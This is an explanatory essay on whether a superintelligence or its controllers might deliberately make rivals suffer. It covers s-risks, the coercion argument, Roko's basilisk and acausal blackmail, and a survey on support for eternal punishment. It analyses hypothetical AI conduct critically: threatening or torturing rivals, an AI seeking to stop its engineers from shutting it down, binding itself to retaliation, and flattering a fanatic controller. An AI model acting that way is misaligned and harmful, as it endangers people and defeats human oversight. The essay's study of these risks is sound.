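# Could a superintelligence deliberately inflict extreme suffering on its creators' rivals?

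## What the question is, and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy. Most writing about the dangers of building one concerns human extinction, usually as a side effect of an AI pursuing some other goal. A smaller literature considers the possibility that a superintelligence, or the people it obeys, would deliberately make others suffer severely. The obvious targets are rivals, meaning any person, group, state or AI system able to obstruct or compete with an AI or its controllers. An AI's controllers are the people whose instructions or values it carries out.

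Suppose a government has a superintelligence, and a laboratory abroad is a few months from finishing its own. The government could buy the laboratory or sabotage its computers. It could also have its AI threaten the staff, or people they love, with something far worse than death unless they stop work. In a second case, an AI with no government behind it learns that its engineers have decided to shut it down, and it looks for a way to change their minds. In a third, two equally strong superintelligences want incompatible things. Neither can easily destroy the other, but one protects a population that the other can hurt.

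### S-risks and their kinds

Researchers call the largest outcomes of this sort s-risks, short for suffering risks. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, defines them as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", a definition he takes from a 2016 essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, require severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today, so he does not count factory farming as an s-risk that has already occurred, although farms now kill tens of billions of land animals a year.

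A regime that used its AI to torture every employee of a rival laboratory would commit an atrocity but still fall far short of this very high bar. The question about rivals is therefore broader than the s-risk literature, because it covers cruelty to a few hundred people as well as cruelty on the scale of galaxies. An argument that makes the small case plausible may not make the large one much more plausible.

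Baumann sorts s-risks by how they come about. An incidental s-risk is a by-product. For example, a civilisation might run huge numbers of detailed simulations for research, and the simulated creatures might suffer although nobody intended it. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. Animals on many planets might suffer from hunger, disease and predation, as wild animals do on Earth. In an agential s-risk, an agent causes the suffering on purpose, as when a dictator uses advanced technology to torment a despised group without end. Deliberately harming rivals falls in this category.

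Baumann calls his scenarios informed guesses and does not claim that they are the most likely. DiGiovanni thinks any given agent is unlikely to have the goal of deliberately creating suffering, though he adds that most of the mechanisms that could lead to it have precedents. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, the host and Sotala agreed that malevolence was an improbable source of astronomical suffering and that badly aligned incentives were a more likely one. But an AI with no ill will towards anyone might still find a threat useful, and Sotala mentioned blackmail in the same conversation.

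### Three routes to deliberate harm

An AI may use suffering as a means to an end, as in extortion or deterrence, which is preventing an act by threatening harm in response. Sotala and Gloor mention an AI that creates simulated minds and mistreats them, or threatens to, in order to blackmail an agent that cares what happens to them. Baumann imagines an escalating war in which each side threatens the worst possible outcomes to make the other yield. Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it, is another example. None of the parties has to want the suffering for its own sake. DiGiovanni points out that when AIs in conflict inflict such harm, they all end up worse off than they would have been under a compromise, so each has a reason to avoid it. But rational human parties are in the same position and still go to war, and he worries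 that the reasons, which game theorists have studied at length, might also apply to machines.

The people who control an AI may want their rivals to suffer. Some people are sadists, who want others to suffer for its own sake. Many more are retributivists to some degree, who believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. DiGiovanni thinks an indiscriminate desire for suffering is rare, but that people commonly feel those who break fundamental norms deserve more pain than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. He expects hostility between groups to strengthen this feeling. An intent-aligned AI, which tries to do whatever its controller wants, would not protect against such controllers. DiGiovanni lists this as a drawback of progress on alignment, which could give malevolent people command of a powerful technology.

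Malice may also arise in the AI itself, against the wishes of everyone who built it. Evolution produced malevolent traits in some humans, and DiGiovanni suggests that training could select for them in machines by a similar process, or that an AI trained on human writing could imitate human vengefulness. He gives Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as an example of imitation. He also describes the near miss, an AI whose goals come close to human values but differ in a way that makes the outcome terrible. Most conceivable goals have nothing to do with suffering, but if designers train an AI to care about suffering, a small mistake might make it seek suffering instead of preventing it. OpenAI once had a harmless version of this problem, when a bug made a language model seek out the poorly rated outputs it was meant to avoid. That case, in a small system, shows that training can reverse a goal,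 but not that such an error would survive testing in a system anyone relied on. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) treats malicious "personas" in language models as an alignment failure of special concern for s-risks. The Center, a London research group, has also been testing whether training in games where one player's gain is always another's loss makes a model spiteful in general.

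*Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, a 2024 essay, distinguishes sadism from spite. In its account, a sadist wants the victim to suffer, while a spiteful agent wants the victim's preferences frustrated, whether or not that hurts. The essay allows that some spite may be desirable, because an agent willing to accept losses to strike back is harder to bully. For defence, a developer might therefore give an AI a disposition that looks much like malice from outside.

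The three routes differ most in what happens once the rival gives in. An AI that used suffering only as a means to make the rival give in has no reason to continue. A ruler who hates the rival, or an AI that has come to value the suffering, has as much reason as before and fewer obstacles. One route may also lead to another. Baumann observes that extreme conflict tends to reinforce sadism, tribalism and retributivism, so a war that began with calculated threats could end with people who want their rivals to suffer.

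### The premise about digital minds

The human body limits how much suffering anyone can inflict. Victims die, lose consciousness, or become too exhausted to feel much, and holding each one takes space and guards' time. A digital mind is a mind run on a computer, whether copied from a brain or built from scratch. If such minds are possible and conscious, these limits would not apply to them. A digital mind would not age, and an operator could save its state and restore it after any damage. The operator could also copy it as easily as any other file, and run it faster than a brain so that it experienced a long time while only a short time passed outside. Sotala and Gloor add that future technology may permit states of mind worse than any that human biology allows. They cite a published estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds, which is the basis for the literature's claim that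 the suffering could be astronomical in scale.

The main objection is that computation may not be enough for consciousness. The philosopher John Searle argued for decades that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. Just as a computer model of a storm gets nothing wet, a computer model of a brain in pain might hurt nobody. Nobody has settled the matter. DiGiovanni says that digital minds could suffer on some theories of consciousness but calls this position philosophically controversial, and Sotala and Gloor describe the requirements for consciousness and suffering as a central unresolved problem. Even people who think digital minds are possible disagree about which programs would qualify. In the podcast interview, Sotala says that Brian Tomasik, an essayist on suffering, thinks any kind of negative feedback may amount to some suffering. Others think suffering requires something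 much more specific, such as a particular kind of self-model.

That second disagreement matters a great deal for incidental s-risks, because if simple programs can suffer, somebody might run billions of them without noticing. It matters less for deliberate harm, because an agent that wants its victims to suffer can pick the design most likely to do so, presumably a faithful copy of a human brain. Strict requirements for consciousness would not prevent this unless they ruled out every program.

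Some cases remain possible even if the stronger claim is true. Sotala and Gloor describe a civilisation that keeps criminals and other undesirables alive indefinitely to punish them, or that heals its victims of every injury. This would require advanced medicine but not digital minds. Threats to hurt simulated people could also still work, because a target who thinks it fairly likely that they can suffer has a reason to give way, even if that belief is wrong. If a cruel superintelligence could hurt only living bodies, it could still do terrible things to its rivals, but it would need very large living populations, probably on many planets, before the result counted as an s-risk.

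### Whether such outcomes are worse than extinction

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give reducing suffering, especially intense suffering, much higher priority than other goals. Some of these views give suffering extra weight but allow enough happiness to outweigh it. Others, including negative utilitarianism, give absolute priority to reducing certain kinds of suffering, so that no amount of happiness can make up for an increase. A related principle, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral.

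A simple calculation in Sotala and Gloor's paper shows how an outcome can rank below extinction. It counts a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and a life that never begins as 0. Even with no special emphasis on suffering, a world with more unhappy lives than happy ones then totals less than zero, which is the total for an empty world. If each unhappy life counts *w* times as heavily as a happy one, the total is negative when unhappy lives make up more than 1/(1 + *w*) of the population. With *w* = 99, that is more than one life in a hundred. If preventing suffering has absolute priority, a single life of the relevant kind is enough. The Asymmetry supports a similar conclusion. If happy lives that never begin are no loss, extinction is bad for the people who die but forfeits no future good to weigh against the suffering.

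Sotala and Gloor support the idea with the common belief that some fates are worse than death. They cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illness, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or being unable to leave bed as worse than dying. As the authors acknowledge, the patients were mostly judging conditions they had only imagined, and a preference about one's own life does not settle how to value a world. People also differ widely. Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016) reports the answers of 1,090 volunteers from social media who were asked how sure they would have to be of reaching Heaven before they preferred a world with both Heaven and Hell to one where death is the end. Of these, 320 demanded certainty, and 69 would take the afterlife even if they were certain of damnation. Their answers to the personal questions hardly correlated with their views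 on the ethics of creating new people.

Many philosophers hold that extinction is at least as bad. Classical utilitarianism gives happiness and suffering equal weight, so the loss of an enormous happy future is an enormous loss, and a classical utilitarian may accept one galaxy of misery in exchange for hundreds of happy ones. But that view cannot accept a world in which the unhappy outnumber the happy over the whole of history. Another argument is that survival has option value, because survivors can keep thinking about ethics and correct their course, whereas extinction is final. DiGiovanni reports the reply that futures with s-risks tend to be ones in which humane values have already lost control, leaving nobody able to correct anything. The reply seems right if an AI or a tyrant has made its power permanent, but much weaker otherwise.

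Researchers also disagree about how likely s-risks are compared with extinction. Sotala and Gloor claimed in 2017 that s-risks were comparable to extinction in severity and probability. DiGiovanni, from the same research community, writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Neither side offers a calculation. The disagreement matters in practice only when a measure against one danger increases the other, and Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that avoid this trade-off.

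### Where the discussion came from

Tomasik began posting essays on utilitarianism and suffering in June 2006, according to the *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) worried mostly about side effects, such as sentient simulations and the spread of wild animals to other planets. He personally estimated a roughly 70 per cent chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduced, without counting happiness. The Foundational Research Institute started work in July 2013. Althaus and Gloor's essay *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) argued that s-risks deserved separate treatment from extinction, and a year later Sotala and Gloor's paper brought the subject into an academic journal. Baumann published his typology in 2018 and his book *Avoiding the Worst* in 2022, and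 Rozas (2023) discussed the book in a philosophy journal, in *Review of the book*. The institute had meanwhile moved to London and taken its present name, as the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced. It is still small, and at the end of 2025 it was trying to raise $400,000 for the coming year, partly to hire one to three more researchers to study malicious personas.

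## The view that extreme suffering would be a useful weapon

Some writers think terror would be an easy way for a superintelligence to influence people or machines that obstruct it. Parts of this argument appear in the online post *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*. Other parts come from a 2010 thought experiment that began on the community blog LessWrong, whose article *Roko's basilisk* describes it in detail.

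### The argument, premise by premise

1. Almost any goal is easier to reach without rivals in the way, so an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop them.
2. A threat moves its target through its size and its probability. If the harm is bad enough, even a modest chance of it can outweigh what the target would lose by giving in.
3. An agent far stronger than its rivals can punish them at little cost to itself.
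4. People fear lasting suffering more than death, so a threat of suffering can move people who would risk their lives.
5. An AI may be able to bind itself to carry out a threat, even if doing so would bring it no benefit when the time came.

If all five are true, an AI with rivals has a reason to threaten them with extreme suffering. It may also have a reason to inflict some, so that they believe the threat.

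Researchers who study AI risk widely accept the premise about rivals. It follows from a more general idea they call instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding interference. An AI built to cure cancer and an AI built to prove theorems both need electricity, and neither can finish its work if somebody switches it off. This gives an AI a reason to stop its rivals, but not necessarily by inflicting extreme suffering. It could instead buy them out, sabotage their computers or kill them.

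The premise about size and probability is close to common sense when the probabilities are ordinary, but it is less convincing when they are tiny. In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger demands a wallet and claims to have magical powers to cause astronomical harm. If the victim decides by multiplying the harm by its probability, the stranger can always name a harm large enough that the victim should hand over the wallet. Most people think handing it over would be absurd, although philosophers disagree about why. An AI therefore could not make an unbelievable threat effective just by making it more horrible.

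An AI with a large enough lead could plausibly punish people using only a small share of its resources. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* points out that machines lack the things that limit human cruelty, including empathy, fatigue and mortality. Its further claim that digital environments remove all physical limits on harm is overstated, because running a mind takes hardware and energy that the AI could use for something else. Still, an AI that controlled most of the world's computers would need only a negligible share of its resources to hurt a few thousand people. It could inflict harm on an astronomical scale with so little effort only if digital minds can suffer, which remains unsettled.

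The evidence that people fear suffering more than death is mixed. The post cites the fear of hell, which it says made medieval nobles pay for cathedrals and monasteries and go on crusade. It cites no historical work, and the nobles had other motives, such as prestige, land and the hope of heaven. People also vary a great deal, as the answers to Slate Star Codex's survey about Heaven and Hell showed. But the argument can work without a claim about people in general, because an AI would need only to find the people whom a threat of suffering would move, or to learn what each of its rivals fears most.

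The argument depends most on the premise about binding. Punishing a rival uses resources and does not undo their refusal, so a rival who understands this may take the threat for a bluff. Humans get round the problem partly through reputation and partly through anger, which makes people retaliate even when doing so harms them. An AI might rewrite its own code so that it had to retaliate, or build a separate machine to do so automatically. According to LessWrong, an agent able to bind itself to keep a promise against its own interests could also bind itself to carry out a threat against its own interests. The trait that makes an AI a reliable trading partner could therefore make it a dangerous blackmailer. However, a commitment influences a target only if the target can see it, and few people could verify what a superintelligence had done to its own code.

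The list leaves out another of the argument's assumptions, that the AI needs its rivals alive and able to choose. If it could remove them more easily than frighten them, it would have no use for the threat.

### How defenders of the view put it

*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* is mainly advocacy, written to persuade campaigners to talk to powerful people about suffering as well as extinction. It concedes that suffering on this scale is less likely than extinction. Its boldest claim is that "coercion is a fundamentally effective optimization strategy", perhaps as a matter of mathematics, and that learning systems might converge on it without being taught.

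The post supports this view by quoting a remark by Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, that AI models tend to do better when users threaten them with physical violence. It suggests that even if Brin is wrong, an intelligent system could learn from its training data that threats are an effective means of control. This is plausible, since human writing contains many successful threats. But Brin was talking about how models respond to threats, not about models making them, and the post offers no experiment or proof for the larger claim. Coercion also could not work in all circumstances, because its success depends on how the targets respond, and it would be wasted on people who never give in.

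The post also describes how an AI that protected humanity could become a target itself. A hostile AI could threaten to torture the people the protector cares about, and might have to hurt some of them to show that it was serious. The post concludes that aligning only one AI "would be a net negative", because it would give the others a reason to torture humans. This does not follow, because the hostile AI would gain from the threat only if it could reach the humans and expected the protector to yield. Even if it did gain, one would have to weigh this danger against everything else the protector saved people from.

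The post's historical example is the conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés was racing rival Spaniards when he attacked the Aztec Empire, and the post says he used torture to break the will of the local people because it was the most effective way to secure resources and win. It suggests that competing AIs might reach the same conclusion while humans still had productive value to them.

The comparison is useful because Cortés's methods could be terrible without his hating anyone. His cruelty fell on the population that he and his competitors both wanted to control, so competition between AIs might be worst for the people caught between them. But the post gives no evidence that torture was the reason he succeeded. Cortés also had many thousands of indigenous allies who wanted the Aztecs defeated, and smallpox killed a large part of the population he was fighting. The most famous torture of the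 conquest came after the Aztec capital had fallen, when the Spaniards burned the feet of the captured emperor Cuauhtémoc to make him reveal hidden gold, and they found little. The condition about productive value also matters, because an AI with its own factories and robots would not need human labour or tribute.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known version of the strategic argument concerns an AI that does not yet exist. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko wrote about a proposal by the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a safe superintelligence should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

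Roko imagined that somebody would eventually build this benevolent AI. Since people die every day that it does not exist, the AI would want to have been built as early as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about the risk of human extinction but did not give all their disposable income to reducing it. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, and the AI would arrive sooner. Roko thought the AI would particularly target those who had considered this argument, because they could better imagine how it would reason. Reading about the idea would then put a person in danger, so it was named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

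The victims in this story are supporters who gave too little, rather than rivals, but if the reasoning worked against them, it would apply more strongly to people who had tried to stop the AI. Roko thought the argument showed that nobody should build an AI with the goal Yudkowsky had proposed, and he wanted a design that could not punish people who were trying to reduce the risk. Many retellings present the argument as a reason to donate, but Roko did not offer it as one.

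Many of the intended victims might be dead by the time the AI existed. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a website hostile to LessWrong, says the AI would punish a simulation of the person instead. The article calls it doubtful that enough information about the dead would survive to make an accurate copy. The threat would also have no effect on people who neither regarded the copy as themselves nor otherwise cared what happened to it.

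#### The decision theory behind it

A future punishment cannot cause a past donation. Roko tried to get around this with decision theories designed for problems such as the prisoner's dilemma. In LessWrong's version of that game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing.

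Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, players consider only what their own choices cause. They should therefore defect, because defecting earns $15 instead of $10 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other player defects. But if the other player is an exact copy, both will make the same choice, so each will get either $10 or $1, and cooperating is better. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory accounts for such links between choices even when neither choice causes the other. So does updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed later.

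Roko extended this reasoning to blackmail. An explanation of his idea on LessWrong uses two agents, Alice, who lives now, and Bob, who will exist later. Alice knows Bob's source code and can see that he will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she does not. If she is certain that Bob will exist, she seems to have a reason to pay.

If Bob follows causal decision theory, the threat fails. Alice can see from his code that he will not spend resources punishing a choice he can no longer change. But if Bob follows timeless decision theory, he may reason that Alice predicted his behaviour by running his code in her head, so his decision to punish and her decision to pay are linked. He would then seem to have a reason to carry out the threat. Writers on the subject call this acausal blackmail, because the blackmailer influences the victim without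 causing anything to happen to them beforehand.

#### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and deleted the post and its comments within hours. Roko had written that one person at Yudkowsky's research institute was already having nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky later said that he had never believed Roko's scenario. He had worried that somebody might find a variant that worked, and he saw no benefit to anyone in spreading the idea.

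LessWrong banned discussion of the subject until October 2015. The ban made the idea famous and kept the counterarguments from frightened readers. Outsiders took it as evidence that the site's members accepted the argument, although according to LessWrong, commenters broadly rejected it from the start. Yudkowsky eventually called the deletion a huge mistake.

A 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider readership, reported by RationalWiki, asked whether people had ever felt anxious about the basilisk. Of 1,606 respondents, 1,275 said no, 142 said yes, and 189 said yes but only because they worried about everything. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not represent the readership, and feeling anxious is different from giving money. Still, about a fifth of respondents had felt some anxiety about a threat that no existing agent had made.

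### The replies to the basilisk

The most common reply is that the AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone after the fact. Yudkowsky gave a fuller version in 2014, because he did not think causal decision theory settled the matter. He argued that the AI would prefer people to believe in the punishment without using any resources to carry it out. The blackmail would give it a reason to follow through only if people understood its reasoning well enough to tell a sincere threat from a bluff. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody, including him, knew enough to make themselves a target even if they tried.

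A later post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, defends a revised version in which the AI is not benevolent and its only goal is to exist in as many possible worlds as it can. The post suggests that the AI could save resources by punishing people in only a small, random share of those worlds. This does not answer Yudkowsky's point about knowledge. If people cannot tell whether the AI will punish anyone, they will behave the same way whether it does or not, so punishing them in even a few worlds would waste resources.

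People can also refuse to give in to such threats. An AI has no reason to threaten someone it predicts will refuse, and if it cannot predict the refusal, it does not understand the person well enough for the scheme to work. LessWrong therefore recommends never giving in to blackmail while still keeping ordinary bargains.

In another discussion, Yudkowsky illustrated a more flexible kind of resistance with two people who must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. If one demands $6 and the other thinks $5 is fair, the second person accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first person then gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so they gain nothing by demanding more than a fair share.

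Refusal is harder for real people than for the agents in these examples. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* observes that many people remain disturbed by the idea even after hearing the counterarguments, and says that some of them may act on it. It compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be safer if everyone refused, but each person fears being the one who refused while others gave in. LessWrong concedes that nobody has formally worked out how rational agents could make themselves immune to blackmail. Refusing is therefore good advice, but nobody has proved that it would always protect the people who did it.

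Another reply is based on a standard objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be so bad. The objection is that a different god might punish those who believe for selfish reasons. Similarly, an AI might punish people for having helped its competitor. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in the original discussion, and Roko accepted the objection in 2020.

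A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, replied that developers will not pick an AI at random from all possible minds. This is correct, so the opposing threats need not cancel out exactly. But to act on the difference, a person would have to know which AIs were likely to exist and what each would demand, and Roko's argument provides no way to find out.

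After these replies, the basilisk gives people very little reason to help build an AI. Roko once put the probability of serious harm to himself at about 1 in 500, but he gave no calculation, and the figure looks far too high.

### Threats before victory and punishment after it

Many of the basilisk's problems arise because the AI does not yet exist when its threat is supposed to work. An AI that already existed could tell its rivals what it wanted, so they would not have to guess which possible AI's demands to meet. It could also punish one rival in front of the others. It would then have an ordinary causal reason to carry out its threats, because rivals who saw the punishment might give in.

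A reader called TomR made a similar point in a 2019 comment on LessWrong's article. He imagined a utilitarian AI that wanted everyone to use self-driving cars, which he assumed would save about 600,000 lives a year. He asked why the AI would not eliminate 100,000 dissenters a year if people opposed the change, since it would still save 500,000 lives. His example shows how living opponents can give an AI a motive that people from the distant past do not. But the AI in his example would only need to eliminate the dissenters, not torment them.

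The strategic argument therefore supports threats before victory much better than punishment afterwards. Even so, it assumes both that rivals can obstruct the AI and that the AI can punish them easily, and these conditions are hard to meet together. While rivals can still stop the AI, punishing them is risky and takes substantial resources. A threat would also reveal that the AI was hostile, and its targets might respond by shutting it down. Once the AI is strong enough to punish anyone easily, human rivals may no longer be able to obstruct it. The argument is strongest between these stages, when the AI can hurt people with little risk but still needs something that only they can provide. It also applies to a standoff between two superintelligences when one can hurt the people whom the other protects.

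An AI could also threaten, before it won, to punish people afterwards. It might tell the staff of a rival laboratory that anyone who kept working would suffer once it had taken control. The AI would not have to use resources on punishment during the struggle, but the staff would have to believe that it would bother to punish them when it no longer needed to. Torturing a captive beforehand would show that the AI was capable of cruelty and willing to use it while it was useful, but not that it would still do so with nothing left to gain.

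After a complete victory, the AI would have nobody left to deter. It might still punish its former rivals if it had irreversibly committed itself to doing so, or if it expected to meet another powerful agent and wanted a reputation for keeping its word. Otherwise, it would continue the torment only out of malice, either its own or its controllers'.

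## The view that the danger lies in the people an AI obeys

Some people worry less about a superintelligence that calculates its own advantage than about one that does exactly what it is told. An obedient AI's treatment of its controllers' enemies would depend on what kind of people the controllers are, and a ruler who hates his rivals may want them to suffer even if their suffering doesn't help him win.

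### Obedience compared with indifference

The argument begins with the standard picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a superintelligence pursues a goal that has nothing to do with people, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It would kill everyone because human bodies and cities contain material it could use, but it would have no reason to keep anyone alive in pain. An AI that served human wishes would take much more interest in particular people, because its controllers do. It might give the people they love long and happy lives, but it might also keep the people they hate alive to make them suffer.

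Defenders of this view see hatred of outsiders as an ordinary part of human psychology. They think many people who tell an enemy to burn in hell mean it and lack only the power to make it happen. If digital minds can suffer, people who used a superintelligence to make their rule permanent could torment their enemies for as long as they liked. Some defenders conclude that nobody should work on alignment, since a misaligned AI that maximized paperclips would at least kill its victims quickly.

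In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), David Althaus and his co-authors write that the worst futures may come from fanatics who misuse an intent-aligned AI, rather than from an AI that has escaped human control. For example, they say that an AI aligned with Stalin probably would not bring about utopia.

Rivals are obvious targets for a controller of this kind, but most rivalry involves no wish to hurt anyone. The head of an AI company usually wants to beat a competitor to market and would be content to see the competitor's staff find other jobs. The danger is greater when competition over AI overlaps with a war, a persecution or a personal vendetta, because the controller may then see the other side as criminals who deserve whatever happens to them.

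### Sadism, retributivism and fanaticism

Unlike sadists, who want others to suffer regardless of guilt, retributivists want only wrongdoers to suffer. Althaus and colleagues point out that ordinary retributivists want to punish only a fairly small number of serious offenders, and do not want the punishment to be extreme or permanent.

Ideological fanaticism could remove both limits. Althaus and colleagues define it as absolute moral certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. All three traits matter. For example, a Nazi who thought he might be mistaken could still change his mind, and a person full of hatred who rejects violence will not act on that hatred. Someone with all three traits may count everyone who disagrees as evil and think no punishment is too severe for them.

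Fanatics and sadists can be quite different. Many fanatics will die for their cause, while sadists and psychopaths tend to look after themselves. Althaus and colleagues suspect this makes people who are malevolent but not fanatical easier to buy off. They also note that many people with cruel traits wish they didn't have them, whereas fanatics are more likely to approve of their own hatred. The combination of fanaticism and malevolence is especially dangerous, and they find it in nearly all the leaders of history's fanatical movements, including Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot. Such a leader gains followers who do terrible things out of conviction.

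Althaus and colleagues consider religious retributivism the more worrying kind because hell is a central idea in both Christianity and Islam. They know of no serious theologian who has proposed that humans should build a hell, and they expect most believers to find the idea blasphemous. But fanatics have tried to fulfill prophecies before. The jihadist group ISIS wasted resources on holding Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. A fanatic with a superintelligence might also want to make scripture true, or a flattering AI might do it for him unasked. Secular regimes have treated some people as undeserving of mercy too, such as traitors and counter-revolutionaries, and a rival AI developer would fit easily into either category.

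The number of fanatics depends on the definition. Althaus and colleagues use support for ideological violence as a proxy and estimate that there are between 500 million and a billion, or 6 to 12 per cent of humanity. Most of their survey data is ten to twenty years old, and people who tell a pollster they support violence may never commit any. Very few fanatics hold significant political power. Althaus and colleagues list only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, and together these have about 2 per cent of the world's population and 0.5 per cent of its economic output. The researchers see almost no chance of such states catching up with the leading AI developers. A fanatic would therefore be more likely to obtain a superintelligence by stealing it or by taking power in a country that already had one.

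### A survey about eternal punishment

Althaus and colleagues at first found it far-fetched that anyone would want to torment enemies forever. To test this, they surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They based their results on the 1,084 people who passed two attention checks, gave a plausible age, said they had answered completely honestly, and did not badly contradict themselves on two questions about percentages.

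Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if hell did not exist, or stopped existing, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The second was that, if they could, they would personally create a system that made deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. The third was that the world should have such a system.

Agreement with a single statement may mean little, so the researchers combined it with two other answers. One question asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, with eleven options ranging from "Not at all" to "Millions of years" and "Forever". Another asked what proportion of the world's people deserve unbearable pain for ever. The researchers counted participants as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with the statement, chose "Forever", and gave a proportion of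 at least 1 per cent, which is about 80 million people.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it does not exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of the participants answered 1 per cent or higher on the question about proportions alone, and a quarter answered 7 per cent or higher. Many were evidently thinking of more than a few famous tyrants.

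Support for creating hell had a correlation of 0.25 with a standard measure of sadism, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers chose a sadism test with no questions about whether people deserve to suffer, so the link does not arise simply from asking the same thing twice. Support for hell also correlated with several items about fanaticism, at between 0.26 and 0.37. The highest correlation was with the view that society should always uphold the participant's own core principles, whether or not other people agree. These correlations are modest. Differences in sadism account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in support for hell, so many supporters were probably not sadists.

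#### How much the answers mean

The filters removed almost two thirds of the survey's participants and left only 13 per cent of those in Pakistan. Of the participants left in Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed that people should create hell, 25 per cent both agreed and chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent also gave a proportion of at least 1 per cent. Such inconsistent answers from people who had passed the filters suggest that many of them had not thought about what they were endorsing. Some may have seen hell as a deterrent that would rarely be used.

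Careless answers are a familiar problem in online surveys that people choose to join. Pew Research Center (2026) used a survey of 11,114 American adults to measure the damage bogus respondents do and to compare attention checks with two other ways of removing them. Althaus and colleagues report that their results held up under looser and stricter filters. They have since added that the headline rates stayed about the same when they dropped every attention check and counted everyone who reached the questions. A stricter sample of 748 people, whose written comments showed they had engaged seriously, gave somewhat less punitive answers.

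Random clicking cannot explain the headline figures. Three of the seven points on the scale count as agreement, and "Forever" is one of eleven options, so a person answering at random would qualify about 3/7 × 1/11 ≈ 4 per cent of the time. But careless people do not always answer at random, and someone who habitually agreed and then picked the last option, "Forever", would qualify every time. It is therefore only partly reassuring that the rates barely changed when participants who failed the checks were included. If those participants had been clicking at random, including them should have lowered the rates.

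The comparison between countries is weaker still. The researchers used professional translators, but phrases such as "deserving people" may mean different things in different languages. They also recruited the British and American participants through one online platform and most of the others through another. The platforms attract different people. Among Americans, 39 per cent of those from the first were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 per cent from the second. Some of the gap between the two groups of countries may therefore come from recruitment.

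Even sincere answers to abstract questions may be poor evidence of how people would act. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) note that between 8 and 40 per cent of Americans supported political violence in surveys, yet it rarely happens. Eternal punishment is further from everyday experience than political violence, so the gap between answers and behaviour could easily be larger. Althaus and colleagues suggest that respondents in a hurry might think they were being asked whether evil people are bad. But they also argue that a superintelligence could make acting on a wish as easy as answering a survey, because its controller would only have to say what he wanted. Acting might take no more physical effort than answering, but a controller would have time to reconsider and would know that real victims were suffering.

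The survey is good evidence that the wish for endless punishment extends beyond a handful of disturbed people. It cannot show how likely a future controller would be to act on that wish, partly because controllers will not be a random sample of the public. Ruthless people may be more likely to seize power, but someone who reaches power through elections or a career in research has had to work with many people who would find such a wish repellent.

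### What past atrocities suggest

Althaus and colleagues also looked at how fanatics have behaved in power. They compiled 116 episodes of deliberate mass killing since 1800 that each caused more than 100,000 deaths, about 266 million in total. The ten worst account for 181 million, and they judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of them, including the Taiping Rebellion in China, the Holocaust and the killings under Stalin and Mao. They attribute the other two, the First World War and King Leopold II's rule in the Congo, mainly to competition between states and to greed.

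Althaus and colleagues attribute 69 per cent of the deaths in episodes with more than half a million deaths to fanatical actors and 16 per cent to non-fanatical actors. Totalitarian regimes account for 60 per cent and democracies for less than 3 per cent. Althaus and colleagues stress that they are not historians and that many classifications are debatable. For example, they split the Second World War into three entries. Adjusting the figures for world population would probably bring the Napoleonic Wars into the top ten and reduce the count from eight to seven. The general pattern would hold with that adjustment, or with the Second World War counted as one entry.

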